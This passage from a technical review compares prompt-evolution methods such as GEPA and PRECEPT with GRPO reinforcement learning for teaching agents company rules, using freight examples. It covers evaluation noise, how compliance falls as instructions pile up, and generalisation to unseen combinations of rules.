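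Most of that failure occurred because the validation sets were too large for the call limit. Five of the seven tasks had 300 validation examples, and GEPA scores the starting prompt on all of them before it writes a new one. A limit of 250 calls therefore ruled out any improvement in 75 of the 105 runs. The other two tasks had 150 validation examples, and there GEPA returned a new prompt in 15 of 30 runs. A sensible developer with 250 calls would choose a smaller validation set, so the 86% failure rate reflects the experiment's settings more than the value of reflection.

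The same runs show how noisy IFBench is. GEPA could not change the prompt there, yet its average score was 1.3 points higher than the score recorded for the identical starting prompt.

BudgetAPO avoids the problem by using one small set of examples for both feedback and selection. It first runs the starting prompt on 16 examples and measures σ, the standard deviation of the scores. It then sets the number of examples for all later comparisons to

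*s = (σ / 0.10)²*

with a minimum of 10 and a maximum of 30. This aims for a standard error of about 10 points in each prompt's average. A task with σ = 0.48 gets 23 examples. Larger sets make comparisons more reliable but leave fewer calls for new prompts. With two new prompts per round, 250 calls pay for 11 rounds at 10 examples but only 4 rounds at 25.

The next table gives average scores over the seven tasks for the model GPT-OSS-20B, whose starting prompt scored 58.8%.

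| Calls | GEPA | BudgetAPO |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 59.2% | 64.9% |
| 250 | 60.1% | 65.2% |
| 350 | 64.3% | 66.4% |
| 500 | 65.1% | 65.2% |

GEPA's score jumps once the budget covers the first validation pass, and by 500 calls it matches BudgetAPO's. On another model, Gemma-4-31B, GEPA needed 1,000 calls to reach the score BudgetAPO had at 250. The choice between them therefore matters mainly below about a thousand calls. Reinforcement learning would hardly have begun by then, since the GRPO training that Agrawal and colleagues used takes 48 attempts per step, and 250 rollouts would cover five steps.

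AdaGEPA speeds up the search by sometimes replacing one of GEPA's three feedback tasks, before an edit, with one that targets a known weakness of the current prompt. If a freight agent kept failing EU orders, for example, AdaGEPA could put an EU order in the next batch. Chen and colleagues report that AdaGEPA scored 51.85% on IFBench with 560 rollouts, compared with 48.89% for default GEPA. On PUPA, with 607 rollouts, the scores were 85.90% and 84.64%. Each score is an average of five runs. Both methods' scores are probably too high, because they come from the same validation sets that the search used to pick prompts.

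The more detailed experiments covered one task, tracking what a customer wants during a conversation. In the first five runs, AdaGEPA led by 3.98 points at 560 rollouts and 2.46 points at 1,120. In a replication with ten runs, it led by 1.58 points at 560 rollouts, but the lead was gone by 1,120. Better-chosen feedback seems to help GEPA find good prompts sooner but to have little effect on how good the final prompts are.

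### When there is little to fix

A study of two newer models did not reproduce GEPA's 20-point gain on HotpotQA. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, ran GEPA with DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, using Claude Opus 4.8 to write the revisions. On HotpotQA, the DeepSeek agent's score fell by 0.64 points, which could easily be chance. For Qwen, GEPA kept the one-line starting prompt.

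Although the tasks shared a name, Agrawal and colleagues had their agent search for the documents it needed, while Giummarra and colleagues supplied ten paragraphs with each question, two of them relevant. In this later experiment, both models already scored above 81% with a minimal prompt. GEPA's large gain in the earlier experiment probably came from better search queries, which the later task didn't require.

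On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, GEPA raised accuracy from 85.2% to 90.8% for DeepSeek and from 82.8% to 90.4% for Qwen. DeepSeek's winning prompt included instructions to output only the boxed answer, give exact values instead of decimals, and write multiple-choice answers in a particular format. These were the grader's conventions, and GEPA found them within 220 rollouts, starting from a one-line prompt that mentioned only the box. For Qwen, the evolved prompt made answers shorter but was so long that total tokens per question rose by 63%.

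The study also offers a way to judge whether a validation gain is real. If an optimiser tries *k* prompts that are no better than the original and keeps the best, luck alone will produce an apparent gain of roughly

*(σ / √n) × √(2 ln k)*

where *n* is the number of validation tasks and σ is the standard deviation, across tasks, of the difference in score between the new and old prompts. For DeepSeek on HotpotQA, GEPA fully validated nine prompts on 100 tasks, and σ was 0.181. The formula gives 3.8 points. The actual validation gain was 1.3 points, and it disappeared on the test set. On MATH-500, the formula gives 3.4 points and the actual gain was 6.0, which did carry over.

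The formula assumes that the prompts' errors are independent, which is unrealistic when each prompt is a revision of another. Giummarra and colleagues treat it as a rough guide. Using it routinely would still help a company with only 100 past orders to test on, since a gain of two or three points on so few orders may be due to chance.

### Moving a prompt to another model

A company that changes models can reuse its old prompt but not its old LoRA adapter, whose matrices fit only the network they were trained for. This is a practical advantage for prompt evolution if the rules in the prompt still work with the new model.

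Agrawal and colleagues tested prompts that GEPA had evolved with Qwen3 8B on GPT-4.1 mini, without changing them, and found that they mostly transferred.

| Task | Starting prompt | Prompt evolved with Qwen3 8B | Prompt evolved with GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 38.00 | 65.67 | 69.00 |
| HoVer | 46.33 | 54.67 | 51.67 |
| IFBench | 47.79 | 49.83 | 52.72 |
| PUPA | 78.57 | 90.05 | 94.47 |
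| AIME-2025 | 49.33 | 52.67 | 59.33 |
| LiveBench-Math | 58.20 | 59.31 | 64.13 |
| Average | 53.03 | 62.03 | 65.22 |

The prompts transferred from another model gained 9.00 points on average, about three-quarters of what GEPA gained by optimizing prompts directly on GPT-4.1 mini. On PUPA, the transferred prompts gained 11.48 points, compared with 15.90 for direct optimization. On IFBench, they gained 2.04 points, compared with 4.93, though both gains are small enough for chance to matter.

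In *Beyond the Answer*, Pandey, Ye and Li (2026) concluded more pessimistically that much of what GEPA had learned was specific to DeepSeek-V3.2, the model they used to evolve the prompts. They ran a simplified version of GEPA on formal algebra proofs and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and then tried the prompts on GPT-5.4-mini, GLM 5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The data support a less pessimistic reading. The evolved prompt did better than the prompt it started from in four of the six pairings of a new model with a task, and equally well in the other two, both with Claude. The pessimistic reading comes from comparing it with a prompt that the researchers wrote by hand, which scored higher in three of the six pairings. Every score is a multiple of 1/36, so each test probably had 36 questions, and the difference in each of those three pairings was one question. With DeepSeek,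 the evolved prompt beat the handwritten one on both tasks, also by one question each.

The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Agrawal and colleagues started from very short prompts, which left plenty of room for improvement on any model, while Pandey and colleagues started from a detailed prompt and compared the result with another detailed prompt. The content of a prompt probably matters as well. Coaching on how to reason may suit one model better than another, but any model that can follow instructions should be able to use a fact about the freight company, such as "hazardous goods go by sea."

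## Tests on unseen combinations with rules kept as text

IFBench tests an agent on new constraints stated in each request. A freight company also needs its agent to handle its first hazardous express order, when the agent has learned a rule for each condition but has never seen the two together. Shahmansoori tested this kind of case by comparing PRECEPT, the March 2026 framework behind the shipping example, with two agents that keep their lessons as text.

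### How PRECEPT learns and applies rules

When PRECEPT has no rule for a task, its language model proposes an answer, and if that fails, the agent tries another. Ordinary code blocks any option that has already failed. Once an answer succeeds, PRECEPT stores it in a table under the exact set of conditions on the task. When the same set comes up again, code reads the answer from the table, so the model cannot misinterpret the rule.

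A new combination has no entry in the table, so PRECEPT can fall back on the atomic rules and the designer's ranking, using the language model to break ties. It can also search for entries with similar wording or overlapping conditions.

An outer loop called COMPASS, which extends GEPA, evolves the agent's general instructions. It runs five candidate prompts through the whole agent, normally on three tasks each, and picks a winner by

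*0.7 × success rate + 0.3 × step efficiency*

where efficiency is higher for agents that need fewer steps. Three tasks is a very small sample. A prompt that succeeds half the time has a one-in-eight chance of a perfect score. PRECEPT adds its current rules to the winning prompt afterwards, so the loop mainly affects how the agent uses its rules, not which rules it has.

One comparison agent is a version of Reflexion, the note-writing method from 2023. The other is a version of ExpeL, a method from the same year that draws general insights from past attempts. Shahmansoori strengthened both by letting them filter their notes by condition code and search by keyword as well as by meaning. All three agents ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

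### From single conditions to pairs and triples

In the composition test, each agent trained on 24 tasks, which covered eight single conditions three times each. It then faced ten tasks that combined two or three conditions, with up to four retries on each. Shahmansoori ran the test with ten random seeds in two domains. In logistics, the agent picks a port for a shipment, and in integration, it picks a service to connect to. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on the first try, with 95% confidence intervals.

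| Test | PRECEPT | Reflexion | ExpeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics, pairs | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 57.3 ± 11.6 | 47.7 ± 14.6 |
| Logistics, triples | 78.0 ± 9.4 | 43.0 ± 13.9 | 40.0 ± 10.1 |
| Integration, pairs | 41.7 ± 33.4 | 18.1 ± 16.4 | 11.2 ± 11.2 |
| Integration, triples | 49.0 ± 25.7 | 17.0 ± 11.5 | 25.0 ± 21.6 |

PRECEPT's lead in logistics is clear, though its interval has zero width only because all ten runs were perfect, and an agent that fails one task in a hundred could easily have produced the same result. The integration results are much less certain. PRECEPT's true success rate on pairs could be anywhere from about 8% to 75%, and its higher score on triples than on pairs is probably noise. Its lead over Reflexion in integration is significant at the 5% level because the test compares the two agents seed by seed. But even with retries, PRECEPT never solved 47% of the integration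 pairs or 42% of the triples.

### What the designer supplied

The designer gave PRECEPT the priority order, so it didn't have to learn which rule takes priority in a conflict. Its perfect score on logistics pairs implies that this order matched the grader's. With four ports to choose from, no agent could get 100 pairs right at the first attempt if the correct answers were unrelated to the atomic rules or the order.

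Shahmansoori's list of improvements to the comparison agents doesn't include the priority order. If those agents had to guess the order from general knowledge, part of PRECEPT's lead comes from extra information rather than from a better way of storing rules. One control would have been to add a sentence to their prompts, such as "Safety rules override compliance rules, and both override preferences."

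The order also leaves many ties. If all four region codes in logistics share the middle tier, 9 of the 28 possible pairs and 23 of the 56 triples have no single highest-priority condition, so the language model has to break the tie. This may be one reason first-try success fell from 100% on pairs to 78% on triples, though the model handled any tied pairs in the test correctly.

Each test task requires only one choice, so PRECEPT isn't penalized for following only the highest-priority rule. The experiment is therefore evidence about resolving conflicts under a known ranking, but a company also needs its agent to combine rules that don't conflict.

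Shahmansoori ran neither GEPA nor a reinforcement learning agent. Shahmansoori argues that GEPA would have to evolve its prompt again for each new combination, but this isn't obvious. A prompt that contains both "hazardous goods go by sea" and "file a declaration for EU orders" already covers a hazardous order to the EU, if the model applies both sentences. In a table of capabilities, Shahmansoori marks "traditional RL" as unable to generalise to new combinations, learn continuously, retain rules or adapt to changed ones. No experiment supports those marks or the table's assumption of "100+" training exposures for reinforcement learning.

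### Arbitrary answers reward lookup

PRECEPT's main comparison covered three domains, including flight booking. Each task had five conditions, and a hash function determined the right answer for each combination of five. The agents trained on each training combination about three times, and the test mixed familiar combinations with some harder, unfamiliar ones.

| Domain | Sets of conditions | PRECEPT | Reflexion | ExpeL |
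|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integration | 6 | 80.0% | 36.7% | 43.3% |
| Booking | 17 | 94.1% | 51.8% | 90.0% |
| Logistics | 4 | 95.0% | 57.5% | 90.0% |

ExpeL came within about 5 points of PRECEPT in booking and logistics, and neither gap was statistically significant. An agent that stores lessons as text can therefore do well on unseen combinations. ExpeL did badly in integration, the domain with the misleading brand names. In some attempts it correctly identified "salesforce-backup" in its written reasoning but still output "salesforce". In one run that Shahmansoori examined closely, three of six tasks failed because the model ignored the relevant insight or stopped using it after a few attempts.

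These tests can't measure composition, because the answer for a set of conditions is unrelated to the answers for its parts. Shahmansoori gives the example of an error code, R-482, that occurs in three sets. The right port is Ningbo for two of them and Hamburg for the third, so an agent that reasonably generalises that R-482 means Ningbo gets the third set wrong. Understanding how rules combine would not help the agent. The only reliable strategy is to memorise each set separately, as PRECEPT's table does.

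A third experiment varied the number of training encounters per set from one to five. It tested only familiar sets.

| First-try success in logistics | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRECEPT | 77.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 87.5% |
| ExpeL | 77.5% | 72.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% | 77.5% |
| Reflexion | 67.5% | 75.0% | 60.0% | 55.0% | 72.5% |

The text-based agents did not benefit steadily from more training. Shahmansoori attributes this to interference between notes about overlapping sets of conditions. In a small pilot with one condition per task, the comparison agents matched PRECEPT after three encounters, which supports this explanation. Real freight rules also overlap, but orders that share a condition usually have related answers, so a note about one order is more likely to help with another.

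*RIMRULE* (2026) describes an agent that stores each learned rule both in plain language and in a structured symbolic form, and retrieves the relevant rules when it needs them. This improved accuracy on both previously used and unseen tools without changing the model's weights. The result suggests that stored rules can help beyond the exact cases that produced them, although an unseen tool is a different challenge from an unseen combination.

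### Turning off the prompt-evolution loop

Since COMPASS was part of PRECEPT throughout, the results so far can't separate the effect of prompt evolution from that of the table of rules. Two further experiments in the integration domain compared two versions of the agent to separate these effects. The loop could replace the general instructions with an evolved prompt in one version but not in the other. Both versions kept the learned rules and could retrieve them.

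On familiar sets of conditions, Shahmansoori describes the benefit of the loop as limited, without giving figures. That is unsurprising, because the table already supplied most of the answers. The second experiment used unfamiliar cases, where the agent had to rely more on the language model's judgement:

| | Loop on | Loop off |
|---|---|---|
| First-try success | 35.08% | 24.42% |
| Success after retries | 49.66% | 36.27% |
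| Average steps | 4.33 | 4.84 |

The first-try gain of 10.66 points is large in relative terms, but it comes from ten seeds whose scores varied widely. An exact test on the paired seeds gave p = 0.0625, meaning that if the loop had no effect, a gap at least this big would appear in about one in sixteen such experiments. Resampling the ten seeds put the gain between 1.80 and 21.24 points, though such intervals tend to be too narrow with so few seeds. Shahmansoori ran the test on unfamiliar cases as a follow-up to a disappointing first test, and follow-up results deserve some extra caution.

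The loop probably helps on unfamiliar cases. It is hard to judge how much of that benefit would carry over to GEPA, because COMPASS's only feedback from the environment was success or failure, and the table of rules was also in use.

### How compliance falls as instructions accumulate

PRECEPT's table can grow without making any single lookup harder, whereas a growing prompt gives the model more rules to read on every task. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measure how compliance changes as the number of instructions rises.

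In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave 15 models writing tasks with one to twelve constraints, such as avoiding a particular letter or writing exactly three paragraphs. A program checked every constraint. The table shows the percentage of individual constraints that each of five models met.

| Model | 1 constraint | 4 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
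| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 90.5 | 80.2 | 53.0 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 78.9 | 83.5 | 66.3 | 37.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5 | 59.6 | 30.2 | 17.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.8 | 28.0 | 12.1 | 11.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.2 | 51.0 | 41.2 | 36.3 |

Averaged over all 15 models, the rate for *k* constraints closely followed

*72.0% × 0.922^(k−1)*

so each added constraint lowered it by about 8% of its previous value. Success on a whole request fell much faster. With eight constraints, the models met 40.7% of the individual constraints but satisfied all eight in only 5.7% of responses. GPT-5.5 first dropped below 50% success on whole requests at seven constraints. For 12 of the 15 models, this happened at three or fewer.

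Vasileva explains the decline by saying that failures are nearly independent, so the success rates multiply. This seems too simple for the best models. With five constraints, Claude 4.7 Opus met 80.2% of them. If its failures were independent, it would have met all five in 0.802^5, or 33%, of requests. It did so in at least 50%, so its failures must have clustered in some responses. A refusal or an answer that runs out of space can break many constraints at once. Lack of space also accounts for some of the measured decline. When DeepSeek V4 Pro had more room for its output, its success rate on whole requests fell below 50% at five constraints instead of three.

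Longer lists are closer to what a prompt optimiser might produce. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models to write short essays under 10 to 160 rules. Five rules were always present, including a word limit and a required closing sentence, and the rest required or banned particular words. These are the percentages of essays that broke no rule:

| Model | 10 rules | 20 | 40 | 80 |
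|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8 | 75.0 | 23.8 | 0.0 |
| Gemini Flash | 91.9 | 82.5 | 31.2 | 1.9 |
| Claude Haiku | 85.0 | 59.4 | 11.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5 | 45.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8 | 35.0 | 9.4 | 0.6 |

At 120 and 160 rules, no model wrote a perfect essay. Longer lists give a model more chances to break a rule, but that explains only part of the decline. If Claude Sonnet 5 had followed each rule as reliably at 40 rules as it did at 10, about 77% of its essays (0.938^4) would have been perfect. Only 23.8% were, so the longer list also made the model less reliable on each rule.

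Layout made little consistent difference. Markdown, plain text, prose and tables all reached the same floor by 80 rules. At 160 rules, moving the rules from the system prompt to the user's message raised compliance by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku but lowered it by 8.7 points for Gemini Flash, so a developer would have to test each model separately.

Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, tested how many rules GPT-4o mini, the model used in all of PRECEPT's experiments, could follow at once. Each rule was to replace one word with another in a meaningless text, so the rules were equally simple and independent of each other. The model could follow about 37 or 38 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly. When every word in the text needed replacing, it could follow only 18 or 19.

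Kutomanov also separated the effects of list length and position. Doubling the length of the list lowered the log-odds of a correct replacement by 0.43, enough to take a model from 95% correct to about 92.5%. Position made no difference within the first eight rules, but rules in positions 65 to 128 were followed less often. A rule that a model follows 95% of the time at the top of the list would drop to about 88% in those positions.

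Tests closer to practical work show similar results. In *SWE-IF* (2025), which uses coding tasks, most of the advanced models scored below 50 on satisfying every instruction when there were three or more. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) found that models became steadily less likely to follow every instruction in a prompt as the number rose to ten, while their success on individual instructions fell less. *AGENTIF* (2025) took its prompts from real agent applications and found that compliance generally fell as prompts became longer or included more constraints. Kutomanov reports that even the best model in that test fully complied with fewer than 30% of the prompts.

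### Prompts that keep gaining rules

A prompt optimiser that adds a rule after each failure could eventually make its agent worse. Suppose 20 rules apply to every booking and the agent follows each one 99% of the time. If failures are independent, it gets 82% of bookings entirely right. Then suppose a twenty-first rule fixes a real problem but distracts the agent slightly, lowering its reliability on every rule to 98.5%. It now gets 73% of bookings entirely right. GEPA's test on three tasks probably wouldn't detect this drop, though a large selection set might.

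The outlook for freight is better than the essay results suggest, though, because most freight rules are conditional. In Eliav's experiment, all 80 rules applied to every essay. A freight prompt might also contain 80 rules, but if only three concern a given order, the agent only has to find and follow those three. Kutomanov's results support this distinction, because a text in which few words needed replacing was much easier than one in which every word did. General advice such as "double-check every booking" applies to every order, so an optimiser should add such advice more sparingly.

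In Vasileva's tests, compliance also depended on the kind of rule, falling about twice as fast for constraints on structure as for constraints on vocabulary. Models still avoided a forbidden word 87% of the time in requests with eight or more constraints, but compliance fell quickly for rules that required counting throughout the response. "Solvent goes by sea" settles a single choice, so it is more like the forbidden-word rule, while a limit on tool calls over a whole job is more like the counting rules.

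Conflicts between rules may be a bigger problem for evolved prompts than for these benchmarks. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, studied up to ten instructions at a time and concluded that growing tension between instructions is an important reason for the decline. Vasileva found almost no interference between particular pairs, but the program that generated the requests had already rejected impossible combinations, including about 98% of candidates with twelve constraints. A reflection model that adds one rule at a time has no such filter. It might write "express orders go by air" in one round and "hazardous goods go by sea" ten rounds later, and the two rules would conflict for any express order of hazardous goods.

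Several methods can limit the damage. An agent can retrieve only the rules relevant to an order, as PRECEPT and *RIMRULE* do, though it may miss one. A developer can also split the job, as *AGENTIF* recommends, so that the call that books transport never reads the paperwork rules. Checking the answer afterwards helps somewhat. Elder and colleagues' correction method raised compliance by up to 7 points with two instructions and 4 points with ten. In Vasileva's tests, a second pass raised success on whole requests by 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 points for GPT-5.5, but had no effect for Claude 4.7 Opus. Asking models to plan before writing gave no consistent benefit.

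None of these studies tested prompts written by an optimiser, so their relevance to GEPA is an inference. They do cast doubt on the idea that PRECEPT led in the composition test because a prompt listing every rule would be too long for the model to follow. Eight atomic rules and a sentence about priorities are far fewer than the 37 simple rules that GPT-4o mini can handle, although applying freight rules is harder than swapping words. An agent with all nine sentences in its prompt might have come close to PRECEPT's score, and testing one would have taken very little extra work.

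## Tests on unseen combinations after reinforcement learning

An agent that keeps its rules as text can have both rules in its prompt when the first hazardous express order arrives. After reinforcement learning there may be no written rules, so how the agent handles a new combination depends on how training changed its weights. There is good evidence that models trained with GRPO follow many writing constraints that were not in their training. The evidence on new combinations comes mostly from mathematics and programming, where success ranges from about two-thirds of tasks to almost none.

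### Training on 54 constraints, testing on 58 others

Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench and used GRPO to find out what kind of training helps a model follow constraints it has never seen. They wrote 29 new constraints, each with a program to check it, and added the 25 from IFEval, an older benchmark of instruction following. For most experiments, they attached these constraints at random to 60,000 to 100,000 ordinary requests, using a list of known conflicts to avoid contradictory pairs. None of IFBench's 58 constraints was in the training set.

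One model with 8 billion weights gained 19 points on IFBench, but some kinds of constraint improved much more than others:

| Unseen constraints on | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 7.0 | 48.1 |
| Sentences | 13.3 | 36.7 |
| Format | 35.2 | 64.3 |
| Counts | 45.3 | 53.1 |

The test constraints were new but related to the training constraints, because the researchers split a single taxonomy into training and test sets. They chose training constraints that would exercise basic skills such as copying, counting and formatting. Training a model to copy one part of a request helps it copy another. These skills could be harder to transfer to a company rule of an entirely different kind.

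GRPO's advantage over a simpler method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), was also much smaller on new constraints than on familiar ones. DPO trains a model on pairs of ready-made responses, one that satisfies the constraints and one that doesn't. With the same prompts and starting model, GRPO beat DPO by 10 points on IFEval (89.65 to 79.67) but by only 1.3 points on IFBench (30.6 to 29.3). The same starting model reached 44.6 on IFBench in the main run, so training data and training length may matter more for new constraints than the choice between GRPO and DPO.

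### Which training data helped

Training on several constraints at once worked better than training on one. Models trained on requests with up to five or six constraints did better on both IFBench and IFEval than models trained on up to three, even though IFBench requests have at most two constraints and IFEval requests at most three. More constraints per request probably give the model more practice at checking each one. They may also make GRPO more efficient, because partial credit makes it less likely that every attempt in a group gets the same score. A developer training a freight agent could therefore include orders with many conditions even if most real orders have only one or two.

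Pyatkin and colleagues also varied the numbers inside the constraints. Training prompts might limit a response to between 20 and 40 sentences, while test prompts limited it to between 1 and 20. Models trained on a separate range consistently did worse than models trained on the test range. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked about as well as training on the test range, and often better. This experiment used only IFEval, so it tested new values in familiar constraints. A freight agent trained only on weight limits above 20 tonnes might similarly mishandle a limit of 5 tonnes.

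When whole categories of constraint were left out of the training data, IFEval scores fell most without length or keyword constraints and barely changed without constraints on capital letters or format. Models apparently learn to follow some kinds of constraint by practicing others, but developers can't assume this will happen for every kind.

The best results on unseen constraints came from base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants, using a template that encouraged reasoning before the answer. With this template, a Llama 3.1 base model scored 54.1 on IFBench, compared with 44.6 for an assistant model built on Llama 3.1, although the assistant model scored 4 points higher on IFEval. Reasoning lets a model list the constraints and check a draft, which would help with new constraints. However, the base models could also write much longer outputs, so the comparison doesn't isolate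 the effect of reasoning.

Separating the task from the constraint helped too. In a second version of IFBench, the model receives an existing answer and must rewrite it to meet a constraint. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained only on ordinary requests, scored 71.7 on the rewriting version and 45.9 on the ordinary one. Adding rewriting tasks to its training raised the ordinary score to 54.8. Agrawal and colleagues' two-call system for IFBench divides the work similarly.

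### Constraint types missing from the training data

Peng and colleagues trained on a narrower set of constraints. Their 22,000 requests averaged 6.2 constraints each, of only five types: length, keywords, format, content and style. On IFEval, the trained model improved on most types, including some it was not trained on. The two exceptions were constraints on how a response starts or ends and constraints on its language, where it already scored 100%. The gains were larger for the types in the training data.

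The training also carried over to new settings. All the training requests were in English and had a single turn, but the model's score on the third turn of multilingual conversations rose from 40.3% to 54.0%. Its score on SysBench, which tests compliance with a system prompt, rose from 33.2% to 54.7%. The SysBench result is the most relevant of these for a company, since an agent's standing rules usually go in its system prompt.

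Good transfer depended on rewarding the constraints that are hard to check. About 78% of the constraints in the training data needed a language model to judge them. When Peng and colleagues removed that judge and rewarded only the constraints that code could check, the trained model scored 59% on CFBench, a broad benchmark of constraint following, compared with 63% for the untrained model and 72% for the model trained with both kinds of check. A freight company that rewards only what its booking system can verify might also get an agent that follows its other constraints less well than before training.

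Both studies train models to follow stated constraints. Because the training requests mix constraints at random, neither study shows how a model trained on two rules separately handles them the first time they appear together.

### Combining skills practised one at a time

Controlled experiments on composition use mathematics, puzzles and programming, where researchers can choose exactly which skills a model is trained on. These experiments do not test constraints, so they apply to freight rules only by analogy.

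Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write programs that simulate objects bouncing inside a polygon. A program passed only if it gave the right position in every test. The 6,000 training tasks covered six complications, such as gravity, a moving container or several objects, but only one at a time. The model solved almost none of the tasks that combined two complications, such as gravity in a moving container, before GRPO and 60–70% of them afterward.

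Combining the skills seems to have caused very few additional failures. The model solved 70–85% of the basic tasks with one complication. If it applied each of two skills successfully at those rates, independently, it would solve 49–72% of tasks that need both, which is about what it achieved on the combined tasks.

The result took a lot of training, though. The model's score stayed near zero for most of the first 200 steps, then suddenly rose to about 70%. With the study's default of 48 tasks per step and 16 attempts per task, the rise came after roughly 150,000 attempts. GRPO had only 24,000 attempts in the comparison with GEPA, and a developer who stopped this training at that point would have concluded that it didn't work.

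*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found almost the opposite in mathematics. It used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 problems that exercised two skills separately, then tested the model on problems that needed both. In one example, the model practises finding the greatest common divisor of two integers and finding the roots of a polynomial, then has to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. Training greatly improved the individual skills, but in almost all pairings the model still failed when a solution required both.

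*RL Grokking Recipe* attributes the difference to how the parts fit together. A programmer can write one module for gravity and another for a moving container, and combine them in one simulation. But many mathematics problems need a new strategy, even if each part is familiar. OMEGA's tests deliberately excluded the easier kind of composition, where a model can solve a problem by applying one skill and then the other. This explanation is convincing but may be incomplete, because the studies also used different models and amounts of training.

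Both studies found almost no improvement on tasks that called for a completely different approach. In one OMEGA matrix-rank task, the untrained model was unusually good at problems that needed an unconventional method, and training on the conventional method removed that ability.

Hazardous goods going to the EU resemble the bouncing-ball tasks, since the agent can file a declaration and book a ship the same way it would do each separately. Hazardous refrigerated goods are harder than anything in OMEGA, because they require a special lorry that nobody could deduce from the two atomic rules. A good mathematician could work out the new strategies needed in OMEGA.

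### Practice on some combinations

A developer can also include some combinations in the training data and test the agent on others. Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Composition-RL*, did this by linking existing mathematics problems. For example, to link a problem whose answer is 7 to one that contains the number 1, they would call the first answer X, replace the 1 with Y, and add that Y is 6 less than X. The model has to solve the first problem before it can solve the second, and the reward depends only on the final answer.

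The researchers trained models on either single problems or linked pairs, and then tested them on chains of three:

| Model size (billions of weights) | Trained on single problems | Trained on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40.27% | 69.39% |
| 8 | 46.42% | 73.73% |
| 14 | 70.09% | 80.35% |
| 30 | 58.49% | 78.38% |

Both columns show models after reinforcement learning, so the difference comes from the training problems, but the models needn't have learned a new way of combining steps. If success on each link is independent, raising the 4-billion-parameter model's reliability per link from 74% to 89% would produce its entire gain. Small improvements in reliability have a large effect on chains, which is also why ordinary training helps with them. In a separate comparison of two smaller models, reinforcement learning on ordinary problems raised accuracy by 2.3 points on single problems and 6.6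 points on linked ones.

The benefit depended on the link between the problems. The 4-billion-parameter model averaged 30.3% across six standard benchmarks after training on linked pairs, 28.1% after training on single problems, and 24.8% after training on the same pairs placed in one prompt without a link. Supplying the first problem's answer also removed the benefit. This is slightly discouraging for freight, because the transport and declaration rules govern separate decisions, so an order with both conditions is more like two unlinked problems than a linked pair.

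In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) tested a different kind of novelty with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 4, 3, 2 and 2 can make 16 as 2 × 2 × 3 + 4. They trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on puzzles with three or four numbers. With 32 attempts per puzzle, the models solved 68–75% of five-number puzzles and 41–45% of six-number puzzles at least once.

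Longer puzzles might only require more of the same steps, so the researchers also removed from training every puzzle built on the solution form A/B + C, including its four-number extensions. The smallest model still learned to use this form, first in three-number puzzles and then in larger ones. It had practised division and addition in other arrangements and evidently learned to rearrange them.

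Some arrangements remained harder than others, even with the same number of steps. When a four-number solution had division as its last operation, the smallest model answered correctly 88% of the time if the work was split evenly between the two sides of the division sign, 77% if most of it came before the sign, and 61% if most of it came after. In the last case, the model has to choose division before it has worked out the divisor. A freight agent that books transport before checking all the conditions on an order has a similar problem, so it may help to have the agent check them first.

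### When no attempt succeeds

The clearest negative result comes from a task that requires only very short programs. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, 2026) uses a small programming language with 119 functions for editing coloured grids. The model is given three pairs of before-and-after grids and has to write one program that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. At first, Qwen3-8B could not do this at all. Ma and Anand taught it single functions by supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce correct answers, and then applied GRPO.

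The resulting model solved at most 1% of two-step tasks, even with 64 attempts per task. Four versions of the GRPO training gave the same result. GRPO probably failed because it had nothing to reinforce. Before GRPO, the researchers sampled 512 programs for each of 500 two-step tasks, and none of the 256,000 programs was correct, so the average success rate was very likely below 1 in 85,000. At that rate, fewer than 1 in 1,300 groups of 64 attempts would contain a success.

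Supervised examples of two-step programs helped much more. With 100 of them in the fine-tuning data, the model solved 18.3% of new two-step tasks within 64 attempts, and with 250 it solved 33.6%. GRPO then added 2.1 points to the model trained on 100 examples and made no detectable difference to the one trained on 250. GRPO did not detectably improve any of the starting models on three-step or four-step tasks.

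The examples had to require two steps. Flipping a grid vertically and then horizontally looks like a two-step program, but a single 180-degree rotation does the same thing. The before-and-after grids also had to rule out shorter solutions. A symmetrical grid looks the same after a mirror flip, so it can't show whether the program includes one. Ma and Anand varied both properties, using 100 two-step examples each time:

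| Two-step programs in training | Grids chosen to rule out shortcuts | Ordinary grids |
|---|---|---|
| No one-step equivalent | 18.3% | 6.9% |
| One-step equivalent exists | 0.6% | 0.1% |

A company's past orders could easily contain the same kind of shortcut. Suppose a customs broker already files the declaration for every hazardous EU order in the records. An agent then gets a full score just by booking a ship, and can train on hundreds of these orders without applying both rules. A developer should check that an agent would fail if it ignored either rule.

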